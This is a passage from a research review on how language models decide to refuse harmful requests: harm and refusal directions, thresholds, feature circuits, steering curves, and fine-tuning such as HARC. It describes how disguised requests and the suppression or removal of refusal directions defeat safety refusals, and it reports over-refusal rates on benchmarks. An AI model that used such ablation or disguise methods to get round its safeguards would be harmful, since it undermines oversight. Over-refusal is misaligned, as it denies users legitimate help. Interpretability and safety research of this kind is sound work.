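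Kompella and Mahajan found that in the last layer the expert blocks push towards refusal and attention pushes against it. Halving attention's contribution in that layer made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 1 of 35 harmless ones. The model's error in predicting ordinary text, measured by perplexity, rose by 9%. This is good evidence that recognising harm and refusing are separate steps, because this change took effect after the model had recognised the harm.

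They conclude that the gap between languages is not a failure to detect harm, but judging by their figures, weaker detection may still contribute. In the middle layers, the average harmful and harmless requests were 1.5 to 1.7 times as far apart in English as in the Indian languages, and a classifier identified harm in English about seven percentage points more accurately. Refused requests also had harm readings up to 0.95 standard deviations higher than answered ones. If models refuse when the harm reading passes a threshold, they should refuse less often where readings are lower. The study's evidence on how refusal builds up during generation comes only from this reasoning model, because the second model writes no chain of thought.

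Fine-tuning can also strengthen the link between the two steps. *HARC* does this by training a model so that harmful requests have high harm and refusal readings together. Let h be the cosine between the activation at the last token of the instruction and the harm direction, and let r be the corresponding cosine for refusal at the template. For each harmful training request, the method adds a penalty:

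penalty = max(0, 0.5 - h) + max(0, 0.5 - r)

If h is 0.6 and r is 0.1, the harm term is zero and the refusal term is 0.4, so training mainly raises the refusal reading. For harmless requests, the penalty is max(0, h) + max(0, r), which discourages any positive reading. *HARC* applies similar penalties during the reply, to catch harm that the model doesn't recognise until then. Two further terms train the model to refuse harmful requests and to keep its replies to harmless requests close to the original ones.

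*HARC* used a language model to grade replies to four kinds of disguised request on a scale of 1 to 5. The harmfulness scores below are average grades, rescaled so that 0 means the tested model always declined and 1 means it always fully complied. The paper calls these scores attack success rates, but they are not the share of requests that succeeded. XSTest and CoCoNot are sets of requests used to measure over-refusal.

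| Model | Harmfulness before and after | Over-refusal on XSTest | Over-refusal on CoCoNot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.43 → 0.09 | 10.9% → 3.5% | 7.4% → 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 → 0.13 | 9.1% → 2.6% | 9.4% → 4.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.62 → 0.06 | 4.8% → 6.5% | 2.0% → 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.52 → 0.15 | 0.4% → 3.5% | 2.7% → 14.8% |

Average scores on tests of general ability barely changed. In Qwen2.5-7B, harmful answers and over-refusal both fell. Lowering a threshold cannot reduce both, so the training must have improved sensitivity. In the two larger models, over-refusal rose, so part of their gain may come from a greater overall tendency to refuse.

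The penalties on the two readings account for only part of the improvement. When *HARC* removed them and kept the rest of the training, the harmfulness score across three kinds of disguise was 0.23 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.40 for Qwen2.5-7B. With them, the scores were 0.12 and 0.17, so the penalties roughly halved the remaining harm. Over-refusal on XSTest also fell. But the formula rewards a high harm reading and a high refusal reading separately, and does not require one to cause the other. The two directions became more aligned in the trained layers, which suggests a closer link but does not prove that the model now refuses because it recognises harm.

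The method was least effective against the disguise that had lowered both readings. Harmfulness for these requests fell only from 0.35 to 0.29 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.42 to 0.34 in Qwen2.5-7B. *HARC* attributes this to the lack of a harm signal that training could strengthen. On requests like these, the models mainly fail to recognise harm, as the threshold view would predict.

### Moving the threshold to the refusal reading

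Defenders of a threshold can reply that it applies to the refusal reading instead of the harm reading. A model could then fully recognise harm and still answer, because something else in the request kept the refusal reading low. This reply is compatible with most of the evidence for separate steps.

Suppose the refusal reading is r = s - u, where s is the harm reading and u is the combined effect of everything in the request that counts against refusal. The chance of refusal is then

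P(refuse) = 1/(1 + exp(-k(s - u - t)))

With a threshold t of 2 and a steepness k of 4, a request with a harm reading of 3 has a 98% chance of refusal when u is zero. If the surrounding text raises u to 1.5, the chance falls to about 12%, although the harm reading has not changed. The effective harm threshold has risen from 2 to 3.5, a shift that the strict form of the first view rules out.

Moving the threshold from the harm reading to the refusal reading also loses much of the first view's usefulness for finding dangerous answers. If refusal depended on harm alone, one could find them by looking at requests with intermediate harm readings. With a threshold on the refusal reading, dangerous answers can occur at any level of harm, so one would also need to know what determines u. The view is also partly circular, because a direction chosen to separate refused from answered requests will tend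 to predict refusal whatever the mechanism. Testing the claim requires checking whether the same direction and threshold also predict refusals for new kinds of request.

Two findings fit poorly even with this version. *HARC* found a disguise that raised the refusal reading in Llama-3.1-8B while the model still answered, and Yin and colleagues found middle-layer heads that pushed more strongly towards refusal when the request was disguised. Neither finding is decisive, because the total reading may still have been below the threshold, and neither study compared refusal rates at equal readings. A reading taken later in the network should follow the response more closely, but it would explain little about why the model responds as it does.

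The harm reading may not be a single quantity either. Zhao and colleagues found that harm directions can differ between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent across them. A harm direction averaged over many categories could therefore give a low reading for a request that the model clearly recognises as one specific kind of harm.

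## The view that refusal combines many specific harm features

Poisoning, fraud and harassment are harmful in different ways, and a language model can represent each with its own features. If refusal depends on how those features combine, a single measure of harm only partly explains it. Lindsey and colleagues found this kind of arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Features for particular harms activate general features for harmful requests, which in turn activate features for refusing. They ask how well the word "funnel" describes the whole arrangement, and how wide the funnel is at its narrowest point.

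If all the specific features feed one number, the model can still refuse by applying one threshold to it. If they feed several numbers, each may have its own threshold, and a request could partly activate many harmful concepts without crossing any threshold.

### The refusal circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues built an approximate copy of Haiku in which 30 million features replace the feed-forward layers. The copy lets them trace a word of the reply back through the features that contributed to it. They then suppress groups of features in the original model to check whether it uses the traced path.

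Their main example of refusal is a request for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Haiku will advertise either product alone but refuses to advertise them together, because mixing them produces chloramine, a toxic gas. Haiku's refusals usually begin with "I apologize", so the researchers traced which features led it to write "I". Features for the words "bleach", "ammonia" and "clean" activated features for the dangers of mixing household chemicals. Those activated features for harmful requests, then features for refusing, and finally features that promote "I". Features for conversations between a person and an assistant also contributed.

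When the features in this chain for the dangers of mixing were suppressed, Haiku wrote the advertisement but added a warning after naming both products. When the harmful-request features were suppressed, it stopped refusing but wrote a public safety notice instead of an advertisement. Features for a specific danger can therefore be active enough to change what the model writes without making it refuse.

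To see whether other harms work the same way, Lindsey and colleagues estimated the connections between features across many texts. Features for assassination, blackmail and criminals all fed a general harmful-request feature. The specific features were active mostly in ordinary text like that used in pretraining, and the general ones mostly in conversations where someone asks an assistant for something harmful. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model many separate kinds of harm and that later training combines them into a general concept of a harmful request. In Mann and colleagues' account, by contrast, a general measure of harm already exists before safety training, which only links refusal to it.

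Reblitz-Richardson found something similar in OLMo-3, whose developers publish versions from different stages of training. The finished model's refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the base model's. That is about twice the similarity expected by chance, so most of the refusal direction formed during later training. This doesn't show that the model's representation of harm is also new.

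The last part of the Haiku study gives the most direct evidence about how many features feed into refusal. Across 200 varied harmful requests, several dozen features consistently influenced refusals. They clustered weakly into groups with different meanings, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that refusal is more complicated than a single linear classifier. The clustering is only suggestive, because features with different meanings can still add to the same total.

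The tracing method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they chose the published examples from among the successes. It also takes the model's attention patterns as given rather than explaining them. The bleach and ammonia circuit is good evidence that Haiku sometimes refuses in this way, but it does not show how often.

### Sums and conjunctions

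Specific features could combine in several ways, and these have different consequences for partly activated concepts. The simplest is a weighted sum:

r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + ... + wₙfₙ

Here each f is the strength of one feature, each w is how much that feature counts towards refusal, and the model refuses when r passes a threshold. Suppose two features each have a weight of 1 and the threshold is 1. If both have a strength of 0.6, the sum is 1.2 and the model refuses, although neither feature alone would pass the threshold.

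A conjunction instead requires both features to be present, for example each with a strength above 0.5. Another rule could be to refuse only when at least one feature is strong enough by itself. The table compares these rules for four requests.

| Feature strengths | Sum above 1 | Both above 0.5 | Either above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | refuse | refuse | answer |
| 1.2 and 0 | refuse | answer | refuse |
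| 0.9 and 0.3 | refuse | answer | answer |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | answer | answer | answer |

If refusal depends on a sum of harm features, many weak signs of harm can add up to a refusal. For example, five features at 0.25 would be enough. If it depends on a conjunction, one missing element prevents refusal, however strong the others are. If each kind of harm has its own threshold, the model answers a request that touches moderately on several harms but reaches none of their thresholds.

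Haiku's behaviour with bleach and ammonia fits either a sum or a conjunction. Under a sum, if each product contributes 0.6 towards a threshold of 1, the model will advertise either one alone but refuse to advertise both together. Haiku's separate features for the danger of the mixture favour a conjunction, since suppressing them prevented the refusal even though the request still named both products.

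A single feature can act as a conjunction by adding its inputs and staying inactive until the sum exceeds a threshold. Suppose the strength of a feature for mixing bleach and ammonia is max(0, b + a - 1), where b and a are the strengths of the bleach and ammonia features. If both are 0.6, the mixing feature has a strength of 0.2. If one is 0.6 and the other is zero, its strength is zero. Later layers can then add this feature to others. Haiku may therefore use conjunctions to recognise specific dangers and sums to combine them, with many small thresholds before the one for refusal.

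An experiment on a request about making a bomb distinguishes the two rules better. When someone asks this plainly, Haiku's features for "bomb" and "make" together activate features for making a bomb, which lead to the harmful-request features. Lindsey and colleagues studied a disguised version that Haiku had begun to answer. When they strengthened a feature for making a bomb to ten times the level it had later in the reply, the harmful-request features became active and Haiku could refuse at once. Early features for the word "bomb" in general, tried at a range of strengths, raised the probability of refusal to at most 6%.

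Activating the topic at ten times its normal strength did not produce refusal, which suggests that the topic has to combine with the act of making something. If refusal depended on a simple sum, enough activation of the topic should eventually have produced it. However, this result comes from a single request, and a tenfold increase is very large.

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, give another reason to doubt a plain sum. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, they found redundant refusal features that stay inactive until earlier features are suppressed. In a plain sum, suppressing one feature would leave the strength of the others unchanged. These backup features also make suppression experiments harder to interpret, because a feature that normally matters can seem unimportant if a backup replaces it.

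### From specific harms to refusal in open models

Researchers can test many more requests in open models than in the Haiku study. Some of the clearest cases involve harmless requests close to the border of refusal. Gemma-2-2B normally answers a question about testing a new bacterium in a laboratory, but when researchers strengthen an early feature for infectious disease, it refuses and mentions the risk of creating a dangerous pathogen. Strengthening a feature for scams makes it refuse a question about how a client should pay for a service. For a request about hugging someone, a feature for sexual content pushes towards refusal, while features for social gestures and farewells push away from it.

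These cases suggest that a specific concept can make the model refuse a borderline request, and that innocent readings also have some influence on its response. But the cases are hand-picked, and the method that finds such features works poorly for requests that are far from borderline.

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested more systematically how harm leads to refusal in the same two models. For each of seven categories of harm, they looked for features that were close to the refusal direction and strongly affected the first word of the reply. They called the features that appeared in every category refusal features (seven in Gemma and ten in Llama) and the category-specific ones harm features.

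Yeo and colleagues then multiplied the strengths of the harm features by -3 and measured the refusal features at the end of the prompt. The refusal features weakened by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Doing the same to random sets with 100 times as many features weakened the refusal features by 5% and 19%. The probability that the reply would start with "I", as most refusals do, fell by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 for the random sets. This is fairly strong evidence that specific harm features help to activate a shared set of refusal features.

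The size of the effect is harder to interpret. Multiplying a feature by -3 changes it four times as much as switching it off does. If the effect were proportional, switching off the harm features would weaken the refusal features by only 12% or 13%. The labels "harm" and "refusal" also depend partly on how the researchers defined them, because they sorted features by how many categories they appeared in, not by what they represent. A general harm feature that appeared in all seven categories would count as a refusal feature.

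The same study compared disguised harmful requests with plain restatements that the models refused. The figures below show how much weaker the features were in the disguised versions.

| Model and response to the disguised request | Harm features | Refusal features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, answered | 49% weaker | 73% weaker |
| Gemma, refused | 30% weaker | 18% weaker |
| Llama, answered | 10% weaker | 40% weaker |
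| Llama, refused | 5% weaker | 10% weaker |

In Gemma, harm features lost about half their strength when the model gave a harmful answer, so partial activation of harmful concepts could explain much of the failure. In Llama, they lost only a tenth, and most of the loss was in the refusal features. This fits better with Zhao and colleagues' view that a model can detect harm without refusing, so the two models may fail at different points.

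If refusal depended only on harm in general, the part of a concept specific to fraud or violence should have no further effect. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* tests this in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using 11 categories of risk. For each category, the researchers wrote 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with similar topics and wording, and took the difference between the mean activations. They also computed a general harm direction from pairs drawn from all the categories. They then removed the general part from each category's direction:

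residual = v_c - (v_c · g)g

Here v_c is the direction for one category and g is the general harm direction, scaled to length one. If v_c is (3, 1) and g is (1, 0), the residual is (0, 1). Steering along the residual does not change the general harm reading in that layer.

The researchers steered harmless requests along each residual and asked the models whether the requests could cause harm, as in Zhao and colleagues' reply-inversion test. The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence had the largest effects in all three models. Those for malware, fraud, economic harm, political campaigning and financial advice had little effect, so they probably represented mostly topic. The categories ranked in nearly the same order in every model, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

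The effect on refusal differed more between models, and in Qwen a larger increase in judged harm did not always bring more refusals. The residual for hate, harassment and violence increased judgements of harm by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1.0% of requests. The residual for illegal activity increased judgements of harm by 5.1 points and made the model refuse 7.1% of requests.

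A higher threshold for refusing than for calling something harmful could explain the first pair of numbers, but not both pairs. If both responses depended on the same quantity and became more likely as it rose, the residual that caused more judgements of harm should also have caused more refusals, but it caused fewer.

The reversal rests on few cases, since 7.1% and 1.0% of about 100 requests are roughly seven refusals and one. A second set of 100 requests gave consistent results overall. The refusal test also steered more tokens than the harm test, because it included the chat-format tokens after the request. That makes the low refusal rate for hate more surprising, but the two tests did not apply exactly the same steering. Within each model the two effects usually went together, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.94, so Qwen's result is best seen as an exception to a strong general pattern.

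### One threshold or several

Such exceptions would make the refusal threshold on general harm depend on the type of harm. Suppose the model refuses when h + c exceeds 2, where h is the general harm reading and c is the contribution of category-specific features. The threshold on h is then 2 - c. If illegal activity contributes 0.5 and hate contributes nothing, that threshold is 1.5 for illegal activity and 2 for hate. At a general reading of 1.8, the model would refuse a request about illegal activity but answer one about hate. Someone who measured only h would find two thresholds, even though the model applies a single threshold to the total.

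Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, make a stronger claim, that models have several independent mechanisms of refusal. They did not average activations to find directions. They used gradient descent to search for directions with two properties. Adding more of the direction must make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it must stop refusals of harmful requests while barely changing replies to harmless ones. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones:

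r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + ... + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0

The b's are perpendicular directions, and any combination of them without negative amounts also controls refusal.

A cone is compatible with a single threshold on one number. Suppose the model refuses when 0.7x + 0.7y exceeds 2, where x and y are the strengths of two perpendicular directions. Increasing x, y or both raises the total. A harmful request with x = 2 and y = 2 has a total of 2.8, and removing either direction lowers it to 1.4, below the threshold. Both directions pass both of Wollschläger and colleagues' tests.

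Wollschläger and colleagues anticipate part of this problem. Perpendicular directions can still affect each other in later layers, so they define two directions as independent only if intervening on one leaves the other unaffected throughout the network. They found several refusal directions that met this stricter condition, which rules out the possibility that one direction works only by activating another. But independent directions can still contribute to the same final total. Optimisation may also find directions that the model rarely uses on ordinary requests.

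Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, found that the 11 refusal directions discussed earlier form two clusters, one for refusals based on safety and content policy and one for refusals of incomplete or impossible requests. If all pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.5, the middle of the typical range, the best single direction would capture only about 55% of the total squared length of the 11 directions.

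The similar effects of steering along these directions are weaker evidence for a single mechanism than they seem. At the strengths used in the main comparison, most directions made the models refuse more than 90% of both kinds of request, and any two directions that make a model refuse nearly everything will look alike. The curves at lower strengths are more informative.

Joad and colleagues found better evidence for a common mechanism using sparse autoencoders. They selected features that were active much more often when a model refused a request than when it answered a harmless one. A small core of these features recurred across the 11 types. Many others appeared in only one or a few types and matched a particular style or subject, such as legal disclaimers. Sums of a few refusal features, weighted by their strengths, closely matched the original directions, with average cosine similarities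 of 0.85 to 0.97. The directions could therefore be different mixtures of largely the same features.

These measurements come from just before the reply, when the model may already be preparing a refusal, so features shared at that point may represent refusing in general more than recognising harm.

Removing directions gave more mixed results. Removing the direction for any one type turned at most 14% of refusals across all the types into answers in Gemma, at most 39% in Llama, and from 1% to 74% in Qwen. Removing one direction computed from a mixture of all 11 types turned 70% to 87% of refusals into answers. The types therefore seem to share a component that directions from single types capture poorly. The low figures for single types are hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper, where removing the safety direction eliminated most refusals on safety grounds.

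Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, asked whether two types of refusal have separate circuits or separate detectors that feed a shared circuit. They compared requests for dangerous content with requests that Gemma-2-9B reveal its own instructions. The directions for the two types of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.25. In a middle layer, suppressing 250 features for dangerous content cut the refusal rate for dangerous requests from 100% to 55% but left the rate for instruction requests at 100%. Suppressing 250 features for instruction requests cut their refusal rate from 100% to 35% and left the rate for dangerous requests at 95%.

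Khindkar and Povarova favour separate circuits because the two sets of features act in different layers. But in a late layer, suppressing the features for dangerous content also made the model more compliant with requests about its instructions, which is what a shared final stage would cause. The experiment used only 10 to 20 test requests of each type. Many of the lost refusals about the model's instructions also became deflections, so the suppression partly changed how the model declined.

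These studies test which directions can cause refusal. Reblitz-Richardson instead tested how much of the information a model represents about a request affects refusal at all. The method was to copy moral content between matched requests, as in the comparison of OLMo-3 and Llama described earlier. The OLMo-3 experiment first copied one direction of moral content, then expanded to 3, 8 and 16 directions. The table gives the effect of copying each portion as a share of the effect of copying the whole activation.

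| Directions copied | Effect on moral judgement | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

The effect on moral judgement kept growing, while the effect on refusal levelled off at about 33%, the share that the harm direction reproduced by itself. Reblitz-Richardson describes the refusal figures as the judgement figures cut off at a "harm ceiling" of 25%. The sweep increases the number of directions copied without varying how strongly any of them is active, so this ceiling is not a refusal threshold, and the sweep cannot show the level of harm at which OLMo-3 refuses or how steeply refusal rises.

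The levelling off also doesn't show that specific harms are unimportant. About three-quarters of what drives refusal in OLMo-3 lies outside the 16 moral directions, and features for weapons or malware could be part of that remainder. The overall gap between judgement and refusal was statistically uncertain, with only 42 pairs of requests. OLMo-3 is also a poor model for studying refusal, because it refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in a separate test.

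In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, the moral content that reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal reproduced a similar share (79%) of the effect on moral judgement. In Qwen2.5-7B, 16 directions reproduced 54% of the effect on refusal and the harm direction reproduced 38%, but 19 pairs were too few for Reblitz-Richardson to determine which pattern Qwen follows. The number of kinds of information that affect refusal thus seems to vary between models. A model whose refusals depend on several kinds could still combine them before applying a threshold.

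### Whether many inputs meet in one number

The threshold view requires a number that the model computes before it starts to reply, and that has the same meaning and predicts refusal at the same threshold for every kind of harm. It isn't enough that all the inputs to refusal eventually combine into one number, which is trivially true because the model assigns some probability to refusing.

Some evidence suggests that harm comes close to this. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained a linear classifier for each of many specific harms and measured how many dimensions their directions span. In all but one layer of the main model, a single dimension accounted for at least 95% of the variance. The directions for different harms were thus nearly parallel, as we would expect if the model combines them into a general signal of harm. In Qwen2-7B, the share was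 smaller.

But a dimension that accounts for little variance can still have a large effect. In OLMo-3, the moral direction that accounted for the most variance was also the most closely aligned with harm, yet copying it reproduced only 3% of the effect on refusal. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, the residuals also changed both harm judgements and refusals, even with the general component removed.

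The same study also provides some of the best evidence for the reply. Steering along a residual does not change the general harm reading in the layer where it is applied. But in later layers, most residuals made activations more similar to the general harm direction, and did so more than random directions that were also perpendicular to it. The network therefore seems to convert some specific harms into general harm as it processes a request. If this conversion were complete and refusal depended only on the result, the residuals that raised general harm most should also have caused the most refusals. The researchers do not report whether this happened, and Qwen's reversed order for hate and illegal activity is a reason to doubt that it did.

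Models also appear to pool contributions to the refusal reading itself. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) measured how closely the output of each feed-forward layer and attention head matched one refusal direction. Feed-forward layers generally pushed towards refusal on both harmful and harmless prompts. Several attention heads pushed towards it on harmful prompts but had little effect, or the opposite effect, on harmless ones. If the feed-forward layers always contributed 1.5 and the threshold were 2, the attention heads would need to contribute only 0.5 for the model to refuse. This would be a single threshold with many inputs, but the study did not test whether equal totals lead to equal refusal rates.

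Reblitz-Richardson found that activations in four models varied along effectively 9 to 15 dimensions at the token just before the reply, compared with more than 30 at tokens that carry the content of a request. The models thus compress information about the request considerably before replying, but not to a single number. The range of 9 to 15 is only a rough guide to how many dimensions refusal uses. Some of them probably represent other things, such as the reply's tone or format, so refusal itself may use fewer.

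The evidence supports a weaker form of the reply. Specific harms share a large common component, and models probably combine much of their influence before refusing. There is less reason to think that a model applies its threshold to the general harm reading. A direct test would match requests about fraud, violence and other harms on their general harm reading and compare how often a model refuses each kind. None of these studies ran such a test.

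Even if the model combines all the features into a single total, errors in those features can still lead to dangerous answers. If Haiku failed to connect bleach and ammonia with the danger of mixing them, the total for the request would be about as low as for an ordinary cleaning advertisement. Lowering the refusal threshold enough to catch the request would make the model refuse ordinary cleaning advertisements too. Training the model to recognise the dangerous combination would be a better fix.

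## Whether refusal switches on abruptly or rises gradually

Whether refusal is abrupt or gradual depends on the steepness k. Under the logistic curve, the chance of refusal rises from 10% to 90% over a range of readings about 4.4/k wide. If readings are measured in standard deviations across ordinary requests, that range is 1.1 standard deviations when k is 4, which makes refusal close to a switch, and 4.4 when k is 1, which covers most requests.

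### How averages hide steepness

Most researchers measure a refusal rate across many prompts and plot it against steering strength. This curve can look gradual even if the model switches abruptly from answering to refusing on each prompt. Suppose it switches at a strength of 1 on one prompt, 2 on a second and 3 on a third. The refusal rate is then 0% without steering, 33% at a strength of 1, 67% at 2 and 100% at 3.

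Larger sets of prompts have the same problem. If every prompt has steepness k and the thresholds follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average is close to a logistic curve with steepness

k_average ≈ k/√(1 + πk²σ²/8)

With σ = 1, the average curve has a steepness of about 1.5 when each prompt's steepness is 4, and about 1.6 when it is 100. The two average curves would be nearly impossible to tell apart in practice.

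Averaging over prompts can make abrupt refusal look gradual, but not the reverse. The slope of the average curve at any point is the average of the slopes of the individual prompts' curves there, so at least one of those curves must be as steep as the average. A steep average curve would therefore be good evidence that refusal is abrupt, while a shallow one would be weak evidence either way.

Tipping points probably vary between prompts. Mann and colleagues had to push some prompts much harder than others, and theory also predicts variation. In the simplified transformer that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed, the context determines where the S-shaped curve sits along the axis of steering strength. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) points out that they derived this position for one context at a time and never compared contexts, so the theory can't be used to predict how much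 tipping points vary in practice.

### Repeated sampling of one prompt

To measure how steeply refusal rises, researchers have to hold the prompt fixed and either sample many replies or read the token probabilities directly. *The Instability of Safety* sampled replies but took no internal readings. It collected 20 replies to each of 876 harmful requests from each of four models, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer.

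For 68% of the requests, all 20 of Llama 3.1 8B's replies got the same label. For 14.3%, fewer than 16 did. One request for harmful instructions produced 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full answers. Refusal is therefore not a perfect switch, but these results don't show how steeply it rises. Mixed outcomes could be uncommon because the rise is steep, or because few requests were near the threshold. The second explanation is quite plausible, because the requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks that consist mostly of plainly harmful requests. The least stable requests were mostly about copyright, where it is less clear that answering does harm.

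Temperature also affects the measured steepness. If a reply can open in only two ways, sampling at temperature T divides the log-odds of refusal by T, so a steepness of k at a temperature of 1 becomes k/T. For example, a steepness of 2 becomes 4 at a temperature of 0.5. Greedy decoding is the limit as the temperature approaches zero, where any curve becomes a step. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests whose five replies did not all get the same label rose from 5.1% under greedy decoding to 12.7% at a temperature of 0.3, 17.2% at 0.7 and 23.6% at 1. Some of the variation under greedy decoding came from hardware rounding differences and the judge's inconsistency. An estimate of k therefore needs a stated temperature, and 1 is the natural choice because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

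### Stable regions

Some of the better evidence that language models can change their output abruptly comes from research on ordinary text. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, recorded the activations A and B of two prompts at the last token, after the first layer. They then ran the first prompt again with its activation replaced by

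A + α(B - A)

for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, and measured how far the final layer's activation moved. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "was in". The output barely changed at first, then changed quickly around the middle, and then barely changed again. The relative scores of the two prompts' most likely next words followed a similar curve. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions.

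Janiak and colleagues repeated the experiment on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books. The jumps were sharper in larger models and became sharper during training, while in models with random weights the change was almost linear. Averaging was a problem here too, because a median curve can sharpen when the jumps line up better, even if no single jump becomes steeper. To avoid this, they also found the steepest slope for each pair and took the median of those slopes.

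If refusal worked this way, small differences in a harm reading would usually have no effect, because the response would change only when a request crossed a boundary. But the study did not look at refusal, and its results may not carry over. The sharp jumps were between dissimilar prompts. In the smallest model, Qwen2-0.5B, the output changed almost linearly between similar prompts, such as two sentences ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". A mildly harmful request and a more harmful version of it may be similar in this sense, although the difference between similar and dissimilar pairs was smaller in larger Qwen2 models. The jump was also smoother when the researchers replaced activations after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B instead of the first, and harm readings usually come from later layers.

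Gemma was a notable exception to the pattern, which matters because Mann and colleagues' evidence for abrupt refusal comes mainly from a later Gemma model. The cause they suggest, gated units, also looks too simple. Janiak and colleagues found that hundreds or thousands of gates switched during an interpolation that crossed only one boundary, so no single gate explains the jump.

No later experiment seems to interpolate between a request the model answers and one it refuses. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) comes closest. It divides activations into regions of a different kind and compares them with the model's responses. Gemma refused every prompt in 23 of the 37 regions that contained only harmful prompts, and Llama did so in 52 of 91. Knowing that an activation lies in a harmful region is therefore not enough to predict refusal. The study did not measure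 how quickly responses change at the regions' borders.

### Curves of refusal against steering strength

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* has the fullest set of steering curves. The test set had 200 requests, 50 from each combination of harmful or harmless and refused or answered. The table shows the share of harmless requests that Gemma-2-9B refused. The first column of results covers seven steering directions from refusals based on safety or content policy, and the second covers four from requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities.

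| Steering strength | Safety and content policy | Incomplete or impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21–29% | 20–24% |
| 30 | 56–82% | 38–40% |
| 60 | 96–100% | 47–71% |
| 100 | 98–100% | 88–97% |

Over-refusal rises over a wide range of strengths, and the safety directions saturate at lower strengths. Less of the rise is visible for harmful requests, because their refusal rate was already 89% to 97% at a strength of 10.

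These curves are weak evidence that refusal is gradual. Joad and colleagues deliberately mixed harmless requests that the model refused with harmless ones that it answered, so the requests must have started at very different distances from the threshold. If each request flipped abruptly at its own strength, somewhere between 10 and 60, the curves would rise in the same way. The difference between the two groups of directions doesn't show a difference in steepness either. If a push along one direction raises the quantity that controls refusal half as much as an equal push along another, its curve will be twice as wide, even though the threshold is the same.

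The start of the Gemma curves is also uncertain. The paper puts both refusal and over-refusal at 50% without steering, because of how the researchers chose the requests. If so, a small push towards refusal would have roughly halved over-refusal, which is hard to believe. For Llama, the results table gives 44% and 26% without steering, so Gemma's true starting rates may differ from 50% as well.

As the strength went from 0 to 1, Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests rose only to between 46% and 60%, depending on the direction. At a strength of 2.5, it was at least 88% for 10 of the 11 directions. Most of the rise therefore came between 1 and 2.5, where the paper reports no measurements.

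*Refusal Steering* relates refusal to a prompt's projection onto the refusal direction instead of to steering strength. For each prompt, a judge labelled five answers from Qwen3-Next-80B, a large reasoning model. The researchers combined the labels into a refusal confidence between -1 and 1, giving more weight to answers the model considered more likely. The correlation between projection and refusal confidence was highest in layer 42, at 0.835.

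A perfect switch would produce a correlation almost as high. If readings followed a bell curve and the model refused exactly the prompts with above-average readings, the correlation would be about 0.80. It would be higher if the prompts fell into two separate groups, as they may here, since the researchers combined politically sensitive questions with ordinary ones, including mathematics and code. They also generated all five answers with greedy decoding, which should make the answers nearly identical. A middling confidence may therefore come more from an inconsistent judge than from a real chance of either response. The correlation shows that the reading predicts which prompts the model refuses, but it provides almost no evidence about how the chance of refusal changes for any one prompt.

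The same researchers pushed the model towards refusal. Its refusal rate on questions about world politics rose from 25% to nearly 50% with little effect on general prompts, and then to 72% with a modest effect on them. When the researchers pushed hard enough to aim for 100%, the model refused most general prompts too. Political questions thus needed smaller pushes than general ones, and this kind of variation makes the average refusal rate rise gradually even if the model switches abruptly to refusing each prompt.

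### Why very strong steering misleads

Very strong steering may not accurately show the whole curve from no refusals to nothing but refusals. A large enough push creates activations unlike any that the model computes from real text, and later layers may respond to them differently than they would to any request. In Llama-3.1-8B, Bigelow and colleagues found S-shaped persona curves that held for steering strengths from -3 to 3 for traits such as narcissism, and from -1.5 to 1.5 for nihilist beliefs. They restricted their main analysis to these ranges because stronger steering moves the activations outside the region where their model of the concept applies.

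The text also degrades. At one layer of Gemma-2-2B, Khan and colleagues discarded about 24% of outputs because they were very short, repeated one token more than 15 times in a row, or were too improbable to be fluent. A keyword counter can still misclassify the remaining outputs. The counter agreed with an independent judge on 78% of replies overall, but on only 60% at a strength of 10 and 50% at 20. Repetitive text contains no "I cannot", so the counter counts it as an answer. The measured refusal rate can therefore level off or fall at high strengths even though the model is not giving useful answers. The figures for individual strengths are rough because each is based on about 20 replies.

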